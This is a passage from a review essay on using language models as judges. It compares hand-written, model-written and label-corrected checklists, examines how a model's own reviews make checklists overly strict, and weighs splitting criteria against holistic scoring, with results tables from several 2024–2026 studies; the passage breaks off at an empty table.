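A judge may also learn the standards behind its training pairs so well that it can't apply others. The evidence on new tasks is mixed. EvalPlanner's small experiment used only maths problems, yet it raised the score on RewardBench, which is mostly not maths. With the full data, Llama 3.3 70B gained 14 points on JudgeBench's maths questions, 12 on reasoning and 6 on knowledge, but lost 2 on coding, which has few questions. Other trained judges' scores vary more across tasks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, JudgeLRM, an 8B judge that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning, scored 86.4% on RM-Bench's maths pairs and 54.2%, close to chance, on its chat pairs.

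Applying new criteria is a harder test for a trained judge than handling new tasks. FollowBenchEval comes closest to testing this, because each request has its own requirements, and J1 raised scores there by 7 to 18 points. But a judge can check requirements such as a word limit without changing its idea of quality. A better test would give a trained judge a rubric that contradicts what it learned, as Alloula and colleagues did with general-purpose models when they redefined "unsafe". Neither EvalPlanner nor J1 was tested this way.

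If a trained judge doesn't transfer, retraining it may be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a judge based on a 1.7B model for about $2.43, using GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels on 3,766 criteria from 500 responses. The judge writes no reasoning, and when it was used to reward another model during training on science questions, it took less than a tenth of the judging time of an 8B judge that writes out its verdicts. The model trained with the small judge also scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594. GPT-4o did the final grading too, which probably favoured the judge trained on its labels. Even so, a judge with written criteria and a little training may not need to reason at length.

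## The case for letting people set and correct the standard

Checklists, context and training can help a judge apply a standard, but somebody still has to choose the standard. Suppose a model writes the checklist for the landlord's notice and includes the question "Does the notice explain why the water will be off?" The landlord never asked for an explanation, though many people would want one, so a judge using this list would fail notices the landlord would happily send.

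Supporters of human standards argue that what counts as good depends on what people want from the work, which a model can predict but not decide. They want people to write the judge's criteria, or at least to grade some outputs and correct the criteria where the judge's grades differ from their own. They don't want people to grade every output, since that would defeat the purpose of having a judge.

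### Hand-written and model-written checks

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this argument on security reports. They invented 12 company cloud systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted problems. In one system, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the account holding the folder kept no access logs. Each system had two correct reports and four faulty ones, which missed a problem, made one up, gave the wrong location for a problem or exaggerated its effects. A judge compared each report with the inventory and answered a checklist. A report passed only if every answer was yes.

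The researchers changed only the checklist, keeping the judge and the reports the same. With six hand-written checks per system, the judge passed 96% of the correct reports. With 12 checks written by Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 4%. It caught every faulty report with both lists. Presenting the checks as a paragraph, or having the judge score each one from 1 to 5, made little difference. Across these versions, the judge passed 96–98% of correct reports with the hand-written checks and 2–8% with model-written lists of eight or 12 checks. With just the four checks that Opus ranked as most important, it still passed only 21%.

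Nearly every model-written check that failed a correct report required something the task did not. For the payroll system, one check required a recommendation to close off the folder, and another required the report to mention minor gaps in the protection against deletion.

The comparison favored the hand-written checks, because the person who wrote them knew which problems the researchers had planted and what a correct report had to contain. Opus had only the inventories, a short description of the task and a request for checks that would show whether a report was correct. Many security teams would want a recommendation, so Opus's checks were reasonable guesses. The result shows that a model left to guess the standard may choose a different one, which the judge will then enforce, but it doesn't show that models write poor criteria in general.

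Asgari and colleagues also conclude that when a checklist judge seems too strict or too lenient, the judge model should be the last thing to check. Their three judges passed nearly the same share of correct reports when using the same checklist, but all three were Claude models. Their verdicts also diverged when the criteria were vague. When the judges rated reports from 1 to 5 on three general qualities and only top scores counted as a pass, they passed 12%, 56% and 79% of the correct reports.

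Without criteria, the judges had the opposite problem. When asked only whether a report was correct, all three passed every correct report, but also 75% to 100% of the reports that missed a planted problem.

### Why long checklists fail good work

When every answer must be yes, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and these errors are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs will pass (0.95^10), even though none of the checks would look bad by itself. Across 12 versions of the security checklists, predictions from this multiplication were within 2 percentage points of the actual share of correct reports that passed.

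Changing how a checklist's answers are combined can therefore matter more than changing its wording. Opus had also written a draft checklist of four to ten checks per system, which passed 5.6% of the correct reports in a larger set of 108. Three rounds of rewording didn't change that rate. Letting a report pass with one "no" raised it to 69.4%, with the judge's answers unchanged.

The looser rule suits a list with too many demands, but it would make a well-chosen one much less effective. In the payroll system, the hand-written checks caught five faulty reports, but four of them failed only one check and would have passed if the rule had allowed one "no".

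### What happens when a model reviews the checklist

Developers often ask a model to review a checklist for gaps and ambiguities. Asgari and colleagues had Opus do this four times, starting from the hand-written checks, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. When they repeated the experiment, it fell to 11%. The share also fell to 6% with the smaller Claude Haiku, and to 64% with Claude Sonnet.

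For the payroll system, for example, Opus added a check for a recommended fix in the first round. In the second, it required the report to mention missing logs on both the account with the payroll files and another account. By the fourth round, none of the correct reports passed.

The instructions partly encouraged this by telling the reviser to look for flaws that no check would catch. But the decline didn't depend on a longer list, since the share still fell to 72% when Opus had to keep the number of checks the same. Only a rule that allowed Opus to delete or merge checks, but not add or tighten them, prevented the decline.

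Having a model test its own checklist didn't reveal the problem. A model wrote 72 test reports and the verdict each should receive, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of these verdicts in every round. Yet with the same checklist, the judge failed 94% of the correct reports in the main set. The model's "good" test reports had passed because it wrote them to its own standard, with recommendations included.

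### Finding the checks responsible

Counting how often each check fails a report doesn't show which checks do the damage, because several may fail the same report. Asgari and colleagues instead divide the responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that the judge answered "no":

share for each failed check = 1 / (number of checks answered "no")

This is a Shapley value, which Kumar and colleagues used to compare the effects of context and criteria. If we add the checks to the list in random order, the first failed check changes the verdict to "fail", and each of the three failed checks has a one-in-three chance of being first.

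After Opus's four reviews, three checks failed each of the payroll system's three correct reports:

| Check | Blame per report | Total blame |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends closing off the folder | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mentions missing logs on both accounts | 1/3 | 1 |
| Mentions a minor gap in deletion protection | 1/3 | 1 |

The total blame is 3, the number of correct reports that the checklist failed. Deleting only one or two of these checks would not rescue any report, because any check left in place would still fail it.

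For faulty reports, the same calculation gives checks credit instead of blame. Counting the faulty reports that only one check caught is also useful, since deleting that check would let them through. The reviews mostly removed useful checks. Of the 186 checks the models deleted across all the revisions, 78 had been the only check to catch some faulty report, and just two had any blame.

These scores depend on the test set. A check gets no credit if the set has no example of the fault it guards against, even if that fault would be serious.

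### Correcting a checklist with pass-or-fail labels

The draft improved greatly once Opus had examples of the right verdicts. Asgari and colleagues showed it 36 reports from four of the systems, along with the judge's answers. Each report was labelled "pass" or "fail" without an explanation. The prompt attributed the labels to security analysts, but the researchers had derived them from the faults they planted. This part of the study tests whether labels can convey a standard, not whether real analysts would agree on one.

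Opus compared the labels with the judge's verdicts and inferred that recommendations and minor observations were optional. Some reports also left out a real risk that was not one of the planted problems, so Opus wrote a broad question about whether the report mentioned every other weakness in the inventory. One revision raised the share of correct reports that passed from 6% to as much as 83%. The share was 75% on the eight systems for which Opus had seen no labels.

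The revised checklist was better than the hand-written one at catching reports that omitted an unplanned risk. It caught all 12, while the hand-written checks caught none because their author hadn't foreseen those risks. Labels can reveal gaps in human-written criteria, too.

Further review by Opus undid this improvement. Opus removed the broad question from nearly every system's list, once calling it "the vague completeness check", and the share of unplanned omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

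The next table compares four of the checklists on the 108 reports. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Checklist | Correct reports passed | Faulty reports caught | Accuracy if 90% of reports are faulty | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 97% | 83% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Hand-written, then reviewed by Opus | 6% | 99% | 89% | 0.52 |
| Revised with labels | 83% | 100% | 98% | 0.92 |
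| Revised with labels, then reviewed by Opus | 81% | 85% | 84% | 0.83 |

The accuracy column shows how a test set can hide excessive strictness. Researchers often build test sets by planting faults, so most of the items are faulty. On such a set, the checklist that fails nearly everything scores higher on accuracy than the hand-written checklist it came from, but its balanced accuracy is close to chance.

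Asgari and colleagues suggest treating changes to a checklist like changes to computer code. Their best method locked the checks that came from people or labels, and rejected any new check that failed a correct report in a labelled set. This method kept nine of ten declining checklists within 5 points of their original quality.

### The same test with human labels

Asgari and colleagues repeated the experiment on 160 chatbot answers from RAGTruth, half of which human annotators had found faithful to their sources. Opus wrote ten general checks in order of importance, and a judge used the first three, the first six or all ten.

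| What the judge used | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

The longer lists forbade small inferences that the annotators had accepted. For example, when a user asked why Oracle had two chief executives, a chatbot answered that the founder had stepped down and named the two people now in the role. The source passages reported both facts, but the judge failed the answer for drawing a conclusion. When the judge read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers.

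Opus then revised the checks using 48 of the human labels. On the remaining answers, the share of faithful ones that passed rose from 43% to 71%, while the share of unfaithful ones caught fell only from 91% to 89%. After one round of self-review, the share of faithful answers that passed fell to 46%. In that review, Opus had removed an exemption for errors in minor details that it had earlier added to match the annotators' verdicts.

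The human labels clearly improved the checklist, but they may only have restored accuracy that the judge had lost by using it. The judge's balanced accuracy was about 0.80 with the corrected checklist, compared with 0.84 without a checklist. The 0.84 covers all 160 answers and the 0.80 only the 112 left after the revision, so the difference may not be real.

### Criteria that change as people grade

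If people are to set the standard, they need to know what it is, and they may not know in advance. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen to help developers define their criteria. It works in four steps:

1. A model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
2. The model writes several possible tests for each criterion, either as computer code or as a prompt for a judge.
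3. While waiting, the developer marks some outputs good or bad.
4. The tool keeps the tests that best match those marks and reports how well they agree.

Nine people who used language models in their work tried the tool. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them decide what their criteria were. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully define their criteria before they see outputs.

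The study was small and used a single task, but its finding is plausible. The landlord might not think to forbid invented explanations until a chatbot invents one about a pipe. The finding also complicates the use of human labels, because a person's first labels may follow a different standard from their last. A team should probably let its graders revise their early labels before using those labels to correct a judge.

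Unlike Opus's self-review, criteria drift can bring the written standard closer to what people want, because the changes come from the person whose standard it is.

### Predicting individual raters

Another problem is that people differ. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each rater's scores instead of averaging them. Professional raters scored conversations with IT-help chatbots from 1 to 4 for overall satisfaction and answered eight narrower questions on topics such as conciseness and citations. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions. A small neural network then learned to convert GPT-3.5's answers into the scores each of the 24 raters would give, using some parameters shared by all raters and others specific to each.

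On 223 real conversations, the typical error in predicting overall satisfaction fell from 0.90 points to 0.42, and the correlation with the raters' scores rose from 0.14 to 0.35. Without the settings for individual raters, the correlation was 0.20.

The error and the correlation are hard to reconcile. Guessing the average score every time gave an error of 0.82, and halving that would normally imply a correlation above 0.8. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlations separately for each rater, which would mean the network mostly learned how generous each rater was rather than which conversations they would like.

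The correlation reached about 0.7 when the network used each rater's own answers to the narrower questions. Those questions therefore captured much of what the raters cared about, and GPT-3.5's answers were the weak point. A newer judge might answer the questions better.

### Criteria written by experts

In some fields, only experts can write useful criteria. HealthBench, a test of chatbots' medical replies, has about 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria written by clinicians. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met. For a patient whose blood pressure medicine isn't working, a suitable criterion might require the reply to name an appropriate second type of drug and a correct starting dose. If the judge were asked only whether the reply was accurate, it would have to work out the right drug and dose itself.

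Such criteria are expensive. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) notes that such datasets can require hundreds of physicians or bankers, and physicians don't always agree with one another. But models don't yet reproduce experts' criteria well. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written criteria with the human-written ones in HealthBench and ResearchRubrics. The models captured some of the general intent but missed the detailed clinical requirements. They came closer when the prompt included human-written criteria for similar questions.

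### How far model-written criteria fall short

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on who writes the criteria. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request, and a senior reviewer combined them. Each judge then picked the better response without criteria, with criteria it wrote itself, or with the human-written ones. The table shows, for five of the seven judges, how often each agreed with people's choices.

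| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

For all seven judges, agreement was 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with the judges' own. More computing didn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's score stayed near 57% with up to 32 sets of model-written criteria, but reached 75% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request.

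In one example, a user asked what the savings would be for an amount of 120,000 over 30 years, but didn't give an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the response to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written criteria checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that assumed a rate of 3%. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods of using a model to write criteria, and each method recovered between 26% and 54% of the human-written ones. CheckEval did best, perhaps because its questions start from categories that people chose.

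The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident, so low scores without criteria are unsurprising. The human criteria could also probably be improved. Annotators wrote their criteria without seeing the responses, which kept them from favouring one, but participants in Shankar and colleagues' study improved their criteria by looking at outputs.

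Even with good criteria, the judges made mistakes, and the best combination agreed with people only about 85% of the time. In one case, a judge marked a response as failing an essential requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

People may not need to write the criteria if a system can infer them from the choices people make. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, did this with 36,591 pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. For each pair, a model suggested criteria that would distinguish the preferred response from the other one. The system learned which criteria mattered for which requests and how much weight to give each. It then added criteria for the pairs it still ranked wrongly or only narrowly got right, and repeated the process. The name comes from support vector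 machines, a classification method that also relies on the cases closest to the boundary.

For a new request, the system selects six criteria from its bank of about 1,000 and combines the judge's answers:

score = sum of (relevance to the request × learned weight × verdict)

The verdict on each criterion is positive if it favours the first response and negative if it favours the second. The first response wins if the total is above zero.

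The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench when it judged with these criteria, compared with 59.0% with its own criteria and 83.1% with the human ones. The bank also worked with four other judges, which scored between 77% and 82%. When Sun and colleagues gave all six criteria equal weight, the score fell to 64.3%. Learned weights had not helped CheckEval, perhaps because all of its questions already suited the task, whereas a bank for every kind of request needs weights to pick out the few criteria that matter.

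This shows that people don't have to write criteria for every request, but they are still involved, because the system learned from tens of thousands of their choices. RubricBench also draws some of its pairs from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system may still have benefited from learning similar annotators' preferences.

The learned and human criteria led to different verdicts on 27% of the pairs, and each was right about half the time when they disagreed. On safety, the human criteria scored 92.5%, compared with 83.8% for the learned ones. On three more general benchmarks, the judge averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% without any. Criteria that the judge wrote itself lowered its average to 78.5%, so a model-written checklist can hurt a judge that already does well.

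Rubricon uses no human labels. It compares answers from a stronger and a weaker model and favours criteria that the stronger model meets more often. Tkachenko and colleagues report that the resulting scores matched those from expert-written criteria 9% better than the next-best automatic method. The weakness is the assumption that what a stronger model tends to do reflects what people want. If stronger models more often add recommendations to security reports, this method could keep the checks that caused correct reports to fail in Asgari and colleagues' study.

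### When the judge doesn't follow the criteria

Human criteria help only if the judge applies them to the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the response. The classifier did better than chance on HealthBench and ResearchRubrics.

It could be harmless that anyone can predict some verdicts without reading the response, because responses will usually fail a requirement to give an obscure drug dose and usually meet a requirement to be polite.

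In a second, more worrying test, Bagaria and colleagues paired responses written to meet a criterion with responses written to violate it. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 38% of 493 pairs. When they reversed the meaning of the criterion, its verdict changed as expected in 17% of cases for one chatbot's responses and 32% for another's. A small model wrote the altered responses and criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, although people checked them. The judge was a small model too, Qwen2.5-7B, so stronger judges may do much better. Still, a team that writes careful criteria should test whether its judge responds to them.

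### What people contributed at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, has used human review to correct judges in a working product. Its judges flag problems in chatbot responses, such as unsafe advice, excessive praise and wrong facts, for staff to investigate. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the staff. In one case, an update to a judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the chatbot had not become less accurate. The choice of judge model mattered in that case, whatever the result with three Claude judges.

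The team made three changes to its 21 judges:

- It chose a model for each judge separately.
- It ran many of the judges up to five times on the same response and raised a flag only if every run found a fault.
- It rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and substantial problems counted, and so that a single item on a list could no longer fail a response.

One old rule flagged any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if it also gave the student specific corrections. The new rule flags a response only if it has at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching.

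On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. On a separate set of 570 severe failures, each of the 21 judges caught all of its test cases.

Staff, some of them current or former teachers, were involved throughout. They read the flags, decided what each judge should detect, and rejected settings that scored well but didn't serve the judge's purpose. They ruled out several versions of the safety judge for passing a chatbot response that ignored a student's signs of distress. They also reviewed every case in the severe set.

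However, we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from this work. Rohlfs and colleagues made the three changes together and say they did not validate the judges against human labels. For three of the judges, running the model three times instead of once reduced flags by about 40%. The team's records suggest that the new rubrics caused most of the remaining reduction.

The rise in precision is also uncertain. The team tuned its judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure them. Staff checked all 88 of the later flags by hand but used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones. Confirmed faults rose from 24 to 43 even as the number of flags fell. The new judges may have found more faults, or the first check may have dismissed some real ones.

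People could also review the cases on which a judge is unsure. MagicSchool's system instead records a case when repeated runs disagree but keeps it out of the main queue. That saves staff time, but people's judgement might add most on borderline faults. Rohlfs and colleagues deliberately left these faults out of the severe test set, so they don't know how many moderate faults their judges now miss.

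## Whether splitting a judgement into parts brings it closer to people's

A judge can apply the same criteria one at a time or all at once, and it isn't obvious which comes closer to people's verdicts. Supporters of splitting expect narrow questions to be easier to answer correctly. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, argues that an overall score makes the judge combine many qualities into one number, which only a strong judge can do reliably. *SESSE* (2026), a method that derives criteria from a judge's own mistakes, says that when two judges disagree on an overall verdict, nobody can tell where they differ.

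The opposing view is that adding up judgements of the parts misses qualities of the whole. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubrics with overall preferences, cites work on qualities that experienced graders recognise but find hard to list. A notice could pass all six of the landlord's questions and still leave tenants unsure what to do. The answers may also not be independent, because a rater's general impression of a text can influence the rating on each criterion, which is known as the halo effect.

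### Using a checklist only when the judge is unsure

Furuhashi and colleagues compared three policies: never using a checklist, always using one, and using one only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. The reasoning behind the last is that a judge that keeps giving the same verdict probably doesn't need a checklist.

They tested eight judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, on two kinds of task. For pairwise comparison they used LLMBar, a set of response pairs on which human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. Some of its pairs are designed to mislead judges. For direct scoring they used the 250 InFoBench responses that three experts had scored from 1 to 5.

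Each judge first gave ten verdicts without a checklist, and the researchers measured how much those verdicts varied. For pairs, they counted the votes for the less favoured response, so a 7–3 split counted as 3. For scores, they took the standard deviation. The judge then used a checklist only if the variation reached a set threshold, and the researchers tried several thresholds.

GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six ways. The first used a basic prompt, and the second also told GPT-4o to consider what a correct answer might contain. The third halved the number of questions, and the fourth raised it by half. The fifth had GPT-4o revise its own draft, and the sixth used the prompt from TICK. The judge answered each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", then gave an overall verdict without a fixed rule for combining the answers.

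Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in pairwise comparison for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type, but for none in direct scoring. All 20 involved four judges: GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B with all six types of checklist, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three. The benefits therefore didn't depend on a judge's size in any simple way, and no type of checklist was best for every judge. Furuhashi and colleagues describe the differences as improvements but don't state whether the baseline was no checklist or a checklist every time. In pairwise comparison, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, so the case for leaving checklists out is weaker than the selective results suggest.

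The contrast between pairs and scores probably comes partly from the task. In a misleading pair, one response may look polished but not do what the user asked, and a question that restates the request draws attention to the failure. In direct scoring, a checklist shows which requirements a response meets but not how many points each is worth. The human labels also differ. The InFoBench experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.35 on the easier instructions and 0.52 on the harder ones, and a small improvement in a judge would be hard to detect against such noisy scores.

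### Sensible questions that lower agreement

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time to see which ones brought a judge closer to people. They did this only with Qwen2.5 7B, on checklists that had clearly moved its verdicts towards or away from people's. In the checklists that had moved its verdicts away, about 40% of the questions were ones whose removal brought the verdict closer to people's, usually only slightly.

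The researchers then read 204 of the most harmful questions. They judged 177 of them (87%) reasonable to ask, and 77% of those matched questions that people had written. So a question that people thought worth asking could still move the judge's scores further from people's overall scores.

Furuhashi and colleagues take this as a sign that people score inconsistently and don't always apply the criteria they would write down. That is plausible, given how little the experts agreed. But a small judge model might also have answered a good question wrongly, or given a correct "no" too much weight in its overall verdict.

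The effect of a question also depended on the rest of the checklist. One task was to rewrite an email asking for a day off in a more professional tone. The question "Does the rewritten email maintain a professional tone throughout?" helped in two of the checklists, made no clear difference in a third and did harm in a fourth. A team that deleted every question that did poorly on one checklist could therefore lose questions that help on others.

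### Adding the parts back up

A more direct test needs people to grade the same material both as a whole and in parts. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used two collections graded this way. The first contains school essays on three assignments. Trained raters gave each essay an overall score, and other raters scored qualities such as organisation and word choice. The second is the same set of InFoBench responses, with the experts' overall scores and yes-or-no answers. The language-model judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

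On the InFoBench responses, GPT-4o's overall scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.536 with people's overall scores. When it answered the yes-or-no questions instead, tau with people's answers was 0.464 with a separate call for each question and 0.167 with one call for all of them. For Llama, the three figures were 0.470, 0.445 and 0.166.

The apparent advantage of overall scores is based on comparisons with different human grades. The next table is a fairer test because it gives tau with people's overall scores for every way the judge graded.

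| Material | Judge | Overall score | Criteria in separate calls | Criteria in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, assignment 1 | GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Essays, assignment 4 | GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| | Llama | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Essays, assignment 6 | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| | Llama | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| InFoBench responses | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
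| | Llama | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

With separate calls, splitting the judgement came closer to people's overall scores in only one of the eight rows, and by 0.01. These results favour asking for an overall score if the aim is to reproduce the one people give.

Much of the loss on the essays may come from the rule for combining scores. Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better than another only if it scored at least as well on every quality and higher on at least one. They chose this rule, called Pareto dominance, because it requires no assumption about how much each quality matters, and they describe the result as a lower bound on agreement. The rule especially penalizes their judges because each score was an average weighted by the probability of each possible score, and such averages rarely tie. An essay that is clearly better on four qualities but 0.01 lower on the fifth doesn't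 count as better.

People gave whole-number scores, which often tie, and ties make dominance easier to achieve. When Huynh and colleagues applied the same rule to people's scores on the separate qualities and compared the result with GPT-4o's overall scores, tau for assignment 1 was 0.57, about twice the 0.28 in the table. The essay criteria also differed slightly, because the raters who gave overall scores for assignment 1 were told to ignore spelling and grammar, while the separate scores included a mark for them.

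The InFoBench figures used a less strict rule, the share of yes answers. Under this rule, the experts' yes-or-no answers had a tau of only about 0.54 with their own overall scores. GPT-4o's separate answers predicted those overall scores nearly as well, with a tau of 0.47. GPT-4o was therefore probably answering the questions fairly well, and most of the gap arose because a share of yes answers measures something different from an overall score.

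Combining the parts into one verdict doesn't have to introduce many errors. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested combining rules on people's scores for each criterion, without a language-model judge. The combined verdict disagreed with the intended human verdict in 0.9% of pairs where one response was at least as good on every criterion, and in 3.9% of pairs where an added rule had to settle a trade-off between criteria. Opponents of splitting would expect more errors on trade-offs, but even there errors were rare. A rule that every item must pass can do far more damage, as the security checklists showed.

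Disagreement among the raters also limits what any of these methods can achieve. GPT-4o's overall scores on InFoBench had a tau of 0.79 with the experts' on responses where all three experts gave the same overall score, but tau fell to 0.22 where all three differed. This supports Furuhashi and colleagues' suspicion that noisy human scores explain some of the apparent failures of checklists, although the experts probably agreed most on responses that were also easiest for a judge to score.

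### One call or many

Asking GPT-4o all the questions in one call hurt its judgements more than splitting them into questions did. Its answers in the single call leaned heavily towards "yes", while its answers in separate calls were distributed more like people's. Huynh and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which an early impression of a response carries over to later questions.

The effect was smaller on the essays, where the judges gave scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Llama's scores agreed with people's significantly better in separate calls on 11 of the 13 qualities across the three assignments. GPT-4o's scores agreed better in separate calls on six qualities and in a single call on four. The order of the qualities also seemed to matter. On assignments 4 and 6, GPT-4o's agreement in a single call was highest for the first quality listed, fell until the third and then rose somewhat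 for the last.

A small judge seems to have more trouble with a long list. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) compared the two methods on answers to medical and scientific questions. A single call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and in seven of eight it made the judge less likely to repeat its verdicts. In a single call, the 3-billion-parameter judge returned "true" more often at every position in the list, particularly in the early and middle parts, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The correct labels came from a majority vote of three stronger models, so the study measures agreement with those models rather than with people.

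Lee and colleagues, by contrast, tried both methods in a pilot for CheckEval and saw no noticeable difference, so they put several questions in each call to save money. They gave no figures for the pilot, and a modest loss could have escaped them. There are also two reasons to expect their method to suffer less:

- **Related questions:** CheckEval groups its questions by sub-dimension, so one call might contain only questions about logical flow. An InFoBench list can jump from a word count to a required format to the tone.
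- **Many answers per score:** CheckEval averages the answers to many questions for each quality dimension. If a judge leans towards "yes" on every text, all the scores rise and the ranking may hardly change. Random errors partly cancel out, too.

The InFoBench results fit the second explanation. GPT-4o's answers in a single call had a tau of 0.167 with people's answers to the same questions, a figure that apparently compares individual answers. The share of yes answers had a higher tau, 0.34, with people's overall scores, so combining the answers recovered some of the lost agreement. Oddly, two different judges fell to almost the same figure, 0.167 and 0.166. Some detail of the set-up, such as how the researchers read probabilities from a list of answers, may have contributed to the drop.

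The difference between scoring one criterion per call and scoring the whole rubric at once may matter less with recent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three judges from 2026 both ways on nine human-labelled datasets. It mainly compared the judges with cheap classifiers that return only probabilities, and its main conclusions were the same with either method.

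Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.23 to 1.82 times as much, depending on the judge. Most of the cost came from the text the judges generated, including their reasoning, and the amount of text rose much less than the number of requests. Two providers also charged less for the instructions repeated in every request. A team with a small judge and a short list of unrelated questions has good reason to pay more for separate calls.

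### Adding context and graded examples to a split rubric

Huynh and colleagues tried to improve the split rubrics by adding background from the raters' guidelines, such as how experts choose sample essays to guide the scoring and how to treat unfinished work. They also added three graded examples, one each of high, medium and low quality, and had the judge score each criterion in a separate call. The human scores stayed the same, so any change came from the judge.

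On the essays, this version raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 qualities compared with a single call, usually by a significant amount. For word choice on assignment 1, tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. This version combines separate calls, background and examples, so the rise can't be credited to context alone. Separate calls alone reached 0.452, so nearly all of the improvement came from the background and examples together. We can't tell from the study how much each of those two contributed.

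The same edits sometimes lowered Llama's agreement. On word choice it fell from 0.547 with separate calls to 0.507 with the edited version, and it also fell significantly on organisation and sentence fluency. On assignment 6, however, the edits raised Llama's agreement on all four qualities. A team may therefore need to retest a set of examples that works for one judge before using it with another.

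Examples seem to help most when they come from the same task. The graded essays answered the same assignment as the essay being judged, and people had scored them on the same qualities. For InFoBench, the examples came from other instructions with other questions. Adding them to separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement only from 0.464 to 0.471 and lowered Llama's from 0.445 to 0.426.

Examples also affected overall scores. When Huynh and colleagues cut the number of graded essays in each prompt from between 10 and 18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on assignment 1 and from 0.695 to 0.687 on assignment 4, but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on assignment 6. Of these three assignments, only 1 and 4 had examples that explained their scores. They suggest that the explanations may have been more useful than the scores, though assignment 6 also had a more specific rubric.

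For overall scores on InFoBench, adding three examples raised tau from 0.536 to 0.585 for GPT-4o and from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama. Neither gain was statistically significant, but both were larger than any gain the examples produced on the separate questions. An example of a response that deserves a 3 can help clarify what a 3 means on any task, but it helps much less with a question such as whether every chapter in a list has a description.

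### Splitting the answer instead of the criteria

Many fact-checking systems split the answer into claims, rather than splitting the criteria, and check each claim against a source. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of doing this. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct answer that left out something in the reference counted as partly supported.

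The prompts told the judge to do one of four things:

- list the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference
- give an overall verdict with correctness and completeness in mind
- list the claims in the reference and check that the candidate covered each one
- list the claims in both texts and make both checks

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and paired each question with two candidate answers, one of them an exact copy of the reference. For ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, the other candidate contained only the first half of the listed answers. For TruthfulQA, it was a false answer, typically a common misconception. The table shows accuracy for two of the judges, the second a much lighter model.

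| Dataset | Judge | Candidate split | Overall verdict | Reference split | Both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
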